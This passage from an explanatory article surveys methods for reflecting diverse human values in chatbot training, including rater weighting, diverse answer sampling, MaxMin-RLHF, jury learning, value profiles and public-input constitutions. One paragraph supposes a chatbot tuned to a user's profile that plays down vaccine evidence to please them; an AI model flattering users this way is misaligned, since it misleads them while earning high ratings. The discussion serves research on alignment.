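The order was the same for the two smaller models. In direct comparisons, the hard-panel model beat the unweighted model 62% of the time, and the soft-panel model beat it 52% of the time.

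### Did representation cause the improvement?

The soft panel has the same training goal as the average hard panel, but it achieved only about a seventh of the hard panel's improvement over unweighted training. This suggests that representation does not explain the hard panel's success.

Repetition may explain some of the difference. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the hard-panel model went through its pairs about 20 times, while the unweighted model went through its pairs twice. Sana and colleagues noticed that models trained on the smaller datasets had moved further from the base model, so they shortened those models' training. The ranking stayed the same, but the hard-panel model still went through its pairs about 12 times. A model trained on data from 145 randomly chosen raters would have been a better check, but the comparison did not include one.

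The researchers also drew only one panel, so their margins of error reflect variation in GPT-5.2's rankings but not variation between panels. Another panel of 145 might have done worse. Even the soft panel's small advantage may not come from demographics, because the unweighted model also lacked the rule of one voice per rater.

Many of the constitution's principles describe things nearly everyone wants, such as balanced information, so a model could rank higher on the test because it was a better chatbot rather than because it was closer to American values.

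Only 56 of the panel's 145 members took part from the United States. The quotas applied to each trait separately, so a panel could meet its quotas for women and for Black people but include hardly any Black women. None of the quotas covered politics. The researchers acknowledge that demographic quotas are imperfect proxies for values.

Weighting has another drawback when a group has few raters. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the population but only four of the 100 raters in a pool. To give the group its proper share, the developer has to count each of the four as 5% of the data, six times as much as any other rater. The effective number of raters falls from 100 to 60. If the group is evenly split on a question, there is a one-in-eight chance that all four raters agree, and training would then treat the group as unanimous. Capping the weights reduces this risk but brings back some of the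 skew.

### Giving raters a real choice

Even a perfectly representative panel can't express a preference if the answers don't differ in the relevant way. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who is struggling with a loss. Some people would want the chatbot to offer religious comfort, and others would want secular comfort. In a simple reward model, the difference between two answers' scores might be

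score of A − score of B = w × (religious content of A − religious content of B) + other differences

where w is how much raters value religious content. If both answers are secular, the first term is zero whatever the value of w. Devout raters and atheists then have to choose by length or tone, and their choices reveal nothing about religion. This is also why preference data hardly changed models' positions in most of Bhatia and colleagues' experiments.

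Zhang and colleagues compared people's preferences with models' answers. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 60 everyday prompts, the researchers prepared two answers that expressed opposing values and one balanced answer. Most of the prompts contrasted traditional with secular values, or survival with self-expression (roughly, whether security or personal freedom comes first). Participants picked their favorite from these three answers and a standard answer from Llama 3.3. The researchers also had 21 models answer the same prompts freely, and used GPT-4o to classify the values in their answers.

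Preferences varied widely within every country. In English, all 21 models leaned almost entirely toward secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of people's scores fell in that range. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models became more traditional in Hindi.

The 41% figure may exaggerate the mismatch. The main analysis excluded every case in which a participant chose the standard Llama answer, so it left out some of the people who were happy with a model's usual answer. Each participant saw only about seven prompts on each dimension, so someone choosing at random would often score 0.15 above or below the middle of the 0-to-1 scale. Some of the variation among participants is therefore noise. But noise can't explain why all 21 models leaned the same way.

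Raters usually compare answers that developers generated independently of one another. If a model gives a traditional answer 4% of the time, only 15% of sets of four independent answers will include one. The researchers instead asked one model to write four answers together and make them represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

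| How the model wrote four answers | Sets with a traditional answer | Sets with a survival-oriented answer |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 15% | 30% |
| Together, with a request for diverse values | 60% | 53% |

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether models could learn a preference from such answers. They fine-tuned Llama models on the choices of GPT-4o, which acted as a rater that always favored one value, such as tradition. With independently written answers, the tuned models beat the originals at expressing that value only about half the time, even when the answers came from 21 different models. With the varied answers, they won about 70–90% of the time. GPT-4o was both the rater and the judge, and it favored one value far more consistently than any person would. The test shows that varied answers make a value learnable, but real ratings would probably have a weaker effect.

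The researchers used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people rated the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts, which makes it possible to study disagreement.

Asking a model for diverse values can also backfire if the model inserts a value clumsily. This probably explains the irrelevant remarks about sustainability that Movva and colleagues found in this dataset.

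### Scoring answers by how much people disagree

More varied answers will probably produce more conflicting ratings, which a standard reward model still reduces to one score. In distributional preference learning, the 2023 method from Siththaranjan and colleagues, the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. In one version, the range is a bell curve with an average μ and a spread σ, and

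P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ converts the number in brackets into a probability using the normal distribution. If A's average is one point higher than B's, raters choose A 92% of the time when both spreads are 0.5, but only 64% of the time when both are 2. A large spread is a sign that something missing from the data, such as who the rater was, affects how people judge the answer.

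If a reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer, a developer can have the chatbot avoid answers that some people would rate very badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, which combine ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. Given prompts designed to get around safety training, an ordinary reward model preferred the unsafe answer about 25% of the time. A model that used a score near the bottom of each answer's predicted range did so about 13% of the time.

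Caution is appropriate for dangerous requests, but it can hurt a minority elsewhere. In the earlier example of the college chatbot, the answer about the grant has an average benefit of 2.0, with a spread of 2.4 because only some people need it. The answer that skips the grant has an average of 0.6 and a spread of 0.5. A rule that subtracts the spread from the average would choose the second answer, despite its much lower average benefit.

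### Protecting the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, is meant to prevent a group from losing out in this way. It sorts raters into groups with similar preferences, trains a reward model for each group, and tunes the chatbot to maximize

(lowest average score among the groups) − β × (distance from the starting model)

where β is the penalty strength. Ordinary training uses a single score for everyone in place of the first term.

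Chakraborty and colleagues reported that their method raised win rates by more than 16% on average, and by more than 33% for minority groups, without making the majority worse off. Both groups can gain when their preferences are compatible. In one of the tests, on the small model GPT-2, the majority wanted positive movie reviews and the minority wanted concise ones, so a short, positive review could please both. A single answer can't satisfy both groups when one wants the chatbot to argue for a policy and the other wants it to refuse.

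When interests conflict, this objective can give a small group close to a veto. Suppose 2% of people want the chatbot to refuse all questions about evolution, and everyone else wants answers. Each group gets a benefit of 1 when it gets its way and 0 when it doesn't. With no penalty, the best model by this standard refuses half the time, which cuts the average benefit from 0.98 to 0.5. The result would be the same if the group were 0.1% of people, because the objective does not depend on group size. A developer could require a minimum group size, but then someone has to decide which minorities are large enough to protect.

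The scores of different groups are also hard to compare. A Bradley-Terry fit depends only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to all of one group's scores could make that group look well off without changing any of its members' choices. The developer needs a rule for putting the groups on the same scale, and that rule may decide which group counts as worst off.

### Predicting what each rater would choose

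Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues published in 2022, lets developers choose explicitly whose judgment counts. A model learns to predict how each rater would judge a comment. A developer then specifies a jury, for example one with six women and four Black members, and the system combines the predicted votes of raters who fit the description. When people who work on content moderation chose their own juries, the verdict changed for 14% of comments. The method can't determine which jury is right, but anyone can see the jury's composition and dispute it.

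The accuracy of jury learning depends on the data. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, compared it with several alternatives on five datasets. Jury learning often came second, but it did much worse on the largest dataset, which covers toxic comments. Their own model contains several small networks and uses each rater's demographics to help choose which two or three make the prediction. This model had the lowest error for every demographic group on the toxic comments, but an ordinary language model outperformed it on Google's DICES conversations, where demographics mattered little.

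In four of the five datasets, at least 85% of the raters in the test data also appeared in the training data. The model could learn their personal habits, so its results on those datasets are weak evidence of how well it would predict new raters' ratings. The model only predicts ratings, and the researchers did not use it to train a chatbot.

A description of a person's values may be more useful than demographics. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, gave a language model some of a rater's past ratings and had it write a short summary of the values behind them. A second model used the summary to predict the rater's other ratings. The researchers measured how much useful information survived as

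share preserved = (error with no information − error with the profile) / (error with no information − error with the past ratings)

Profiles written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro preserved more than 70% of the error reduction from past ratings on all four large datasets. That reduction can be small, so the profiles don't necessarily explain 70% of people's differences. For example, if past ratings cut the error from 1.00 to 0.90, a profile that cuts it to 0.93 preserves 70% of the reduction.

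Demographics helped little except on OpinionQA's polls, where political affiliation was a strong predictor. Sorensen and colleagues also sorted raters into groups by value profile. On DICES and OpinionQA, two groups preserved more than half of the information about raters, and eight did about as well as a separate profile for each person. Grouping worked less well on two other datasets, which covered hate speech and moral judgments. Where grouping works, a developer could recruit raters from each value group instead of relying on age and ethnicity.

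The same technology could give every user a chatbot that shares their values, which would avoid many of the conflicts between groups. But if a profile describes someone as distrustful of doctors, a chatbot trained to please that person might play down the evidence for a vaccine. The user would probably rate the answer highly, so user ratings would not reveal the harm. PRISM participants' answers also showed that not everyone wants a like-minded chatbot. A developer could let a profile affect tone and advice on personal choices but not factual claims, although people disagree about which claims are factual.

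### Can a model stand in for missing raters?

When a rater pool has few members of a group, developers can tell a language model to answer as one of them. Xu and colleagues generated ratings this way and found that they matched people's ratings moderately well. Occhipinti and colleagues ran a more detailed test on 23 open models. Each model rated the offensiveness, politeness or intimacy of texts that people from known demographic groups had already rated. The model rated the texts once without instructions about identity and again with a profile such as "woman" or "Black".

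Without a profile, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated people. Adding a profile barely changed the fine-tuned models' average accuracy, because gains for some groups offset losses for others. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far a group's actual ratings differed from the average and how far the profile moved the fine-tuned models' ratings.

| Task and group | Actual difference from the average | Shift caused by the profile |
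|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Offensiveness, Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Politeness, Asian | −0.027 | +0.029 |

Black raters found the comments more offensive than average, but models asked to answer as Black people exaggerated the difference by about half. Women's ratings hardly differed from the average, yet the models portrayed women as noticeably more sensitive. Asian raters judged emails less polite than average, but the models rated them more polite when answering as Asian people. On offensiveness, asking a model to answer as a Black person matched Black raters' judgments less well than leaving race out of the prompt.

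Base models improved for every group when given a profile, which led Occhipinti and colleagues to suspect that fine-tuning was part of the problem. Larger models were more accurate overall but no better at using a profile. The largest had 70 billion parameters, so today's leading models may do better. To find out, a developer would need real ratings from the group, which would mean recruiting some of the people it wanted to replace.

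In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) built a safety test of 43,050 prompts with demographic labels. They used three models as the raters and collected no new human ratings. They treat the models' low sensitivity to demographics as a sign of robustness, but it could equally mean that the models failed to reproduce differences that human raters would have shown.

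### Rules written with public input

A developer can ask people what a model's rules should be instead of using their ratings. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, did this with about 1,000 Americans who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The participants proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers turned the most widely supported rules into the 75 principles that Sana and colleagues later used in their test. Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own, using AI feedback for both.

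The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than the model trained on Anthropic's own principles on a test of stereotypes in nine categories, such as age and disability. The two models did about equally well at language and mathematics. Public input did not noticeably change the political lean measured by OpinionQA. One reason may be that about half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's principles. Another may be that the researchers left out proposals on which groups of participants disagreed. Rules chosen by consensus give a model little guidance on abortion or immigration, where a skew would matter most.

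Each proposal also received only about 34 votes on average, which gives a margin of error of up to 17 percentage points, although some proposals will have received many more votes. In newer work, researchers also ask people for their reasons. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for generating principles that represent what users generally expect of AI.

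OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of whom lived in the United States. Participants ranked four answers to each of five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their rankings, without reading OpenAI's Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

People agreed with GPT-5's rankings about 80% of the time. If that figure refers to pairs of answers, most people must have chosen the same answer in most pairs, because a single ranking could not otherwise match 80% of choices. The disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5's training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from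 earlier raters' preferences rather than the text of the Model Spec.

OpenAI looked for changes that would bring the rules closer to participants' views, then reviewed the proposals internally. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, gives the wording of one adopted change. The old text allowed general persuasive political content unless it exploited the characteristics of a person or group. The new text specifies that this covers content for a broad audience on any political subject, including a particular politician or party.

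OpenAI did not adopt two other popular proposals, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). Many participants wanted the chatbot to write political content tailored to particular people, but the company rejected this because of the risk of mass political targeting. Many also supported erotica for consenting adults, which the company postponed pending more research. Rejecting tailored political content is easy to defend, since participants judged one answer at a time and had no reason to consider the effect of many such messages. But the company decided which public preferences to follow, and it did not check its final wording with the participants.

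The survey concentrated on views that participants shared. A follow-up, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, kept more of the disagreement. Participants had rated criteria for a good answer to each prompt from −10 to 10 and could add their own. In the full version of the dataset, each criterion that an answer meets contributes

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

to the answer's score. Only the author rated a criterion that a participant added, so one person's own criterion with a rating of 10 counts as much as one that 16 people gave an average of 5. This protects unusual views, but it also gives a lone enthusiast a lot of influence.

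To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individual participants preferred the higher-scoring answer slightly more than 60% of the time, and the scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. People who had not taken part in the first study agreed with the scores about as often as those who had.

A shorter version keeps up to four popular and mutually compatible criteria per prompt. It predicted rankings just as well, which would make it attractive for training, but it omits some minority requests. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, its criteria are a neutral tone, cited facts, simple analogies and a mention of gender equality, but not a participant's request to explain the Islamic context.
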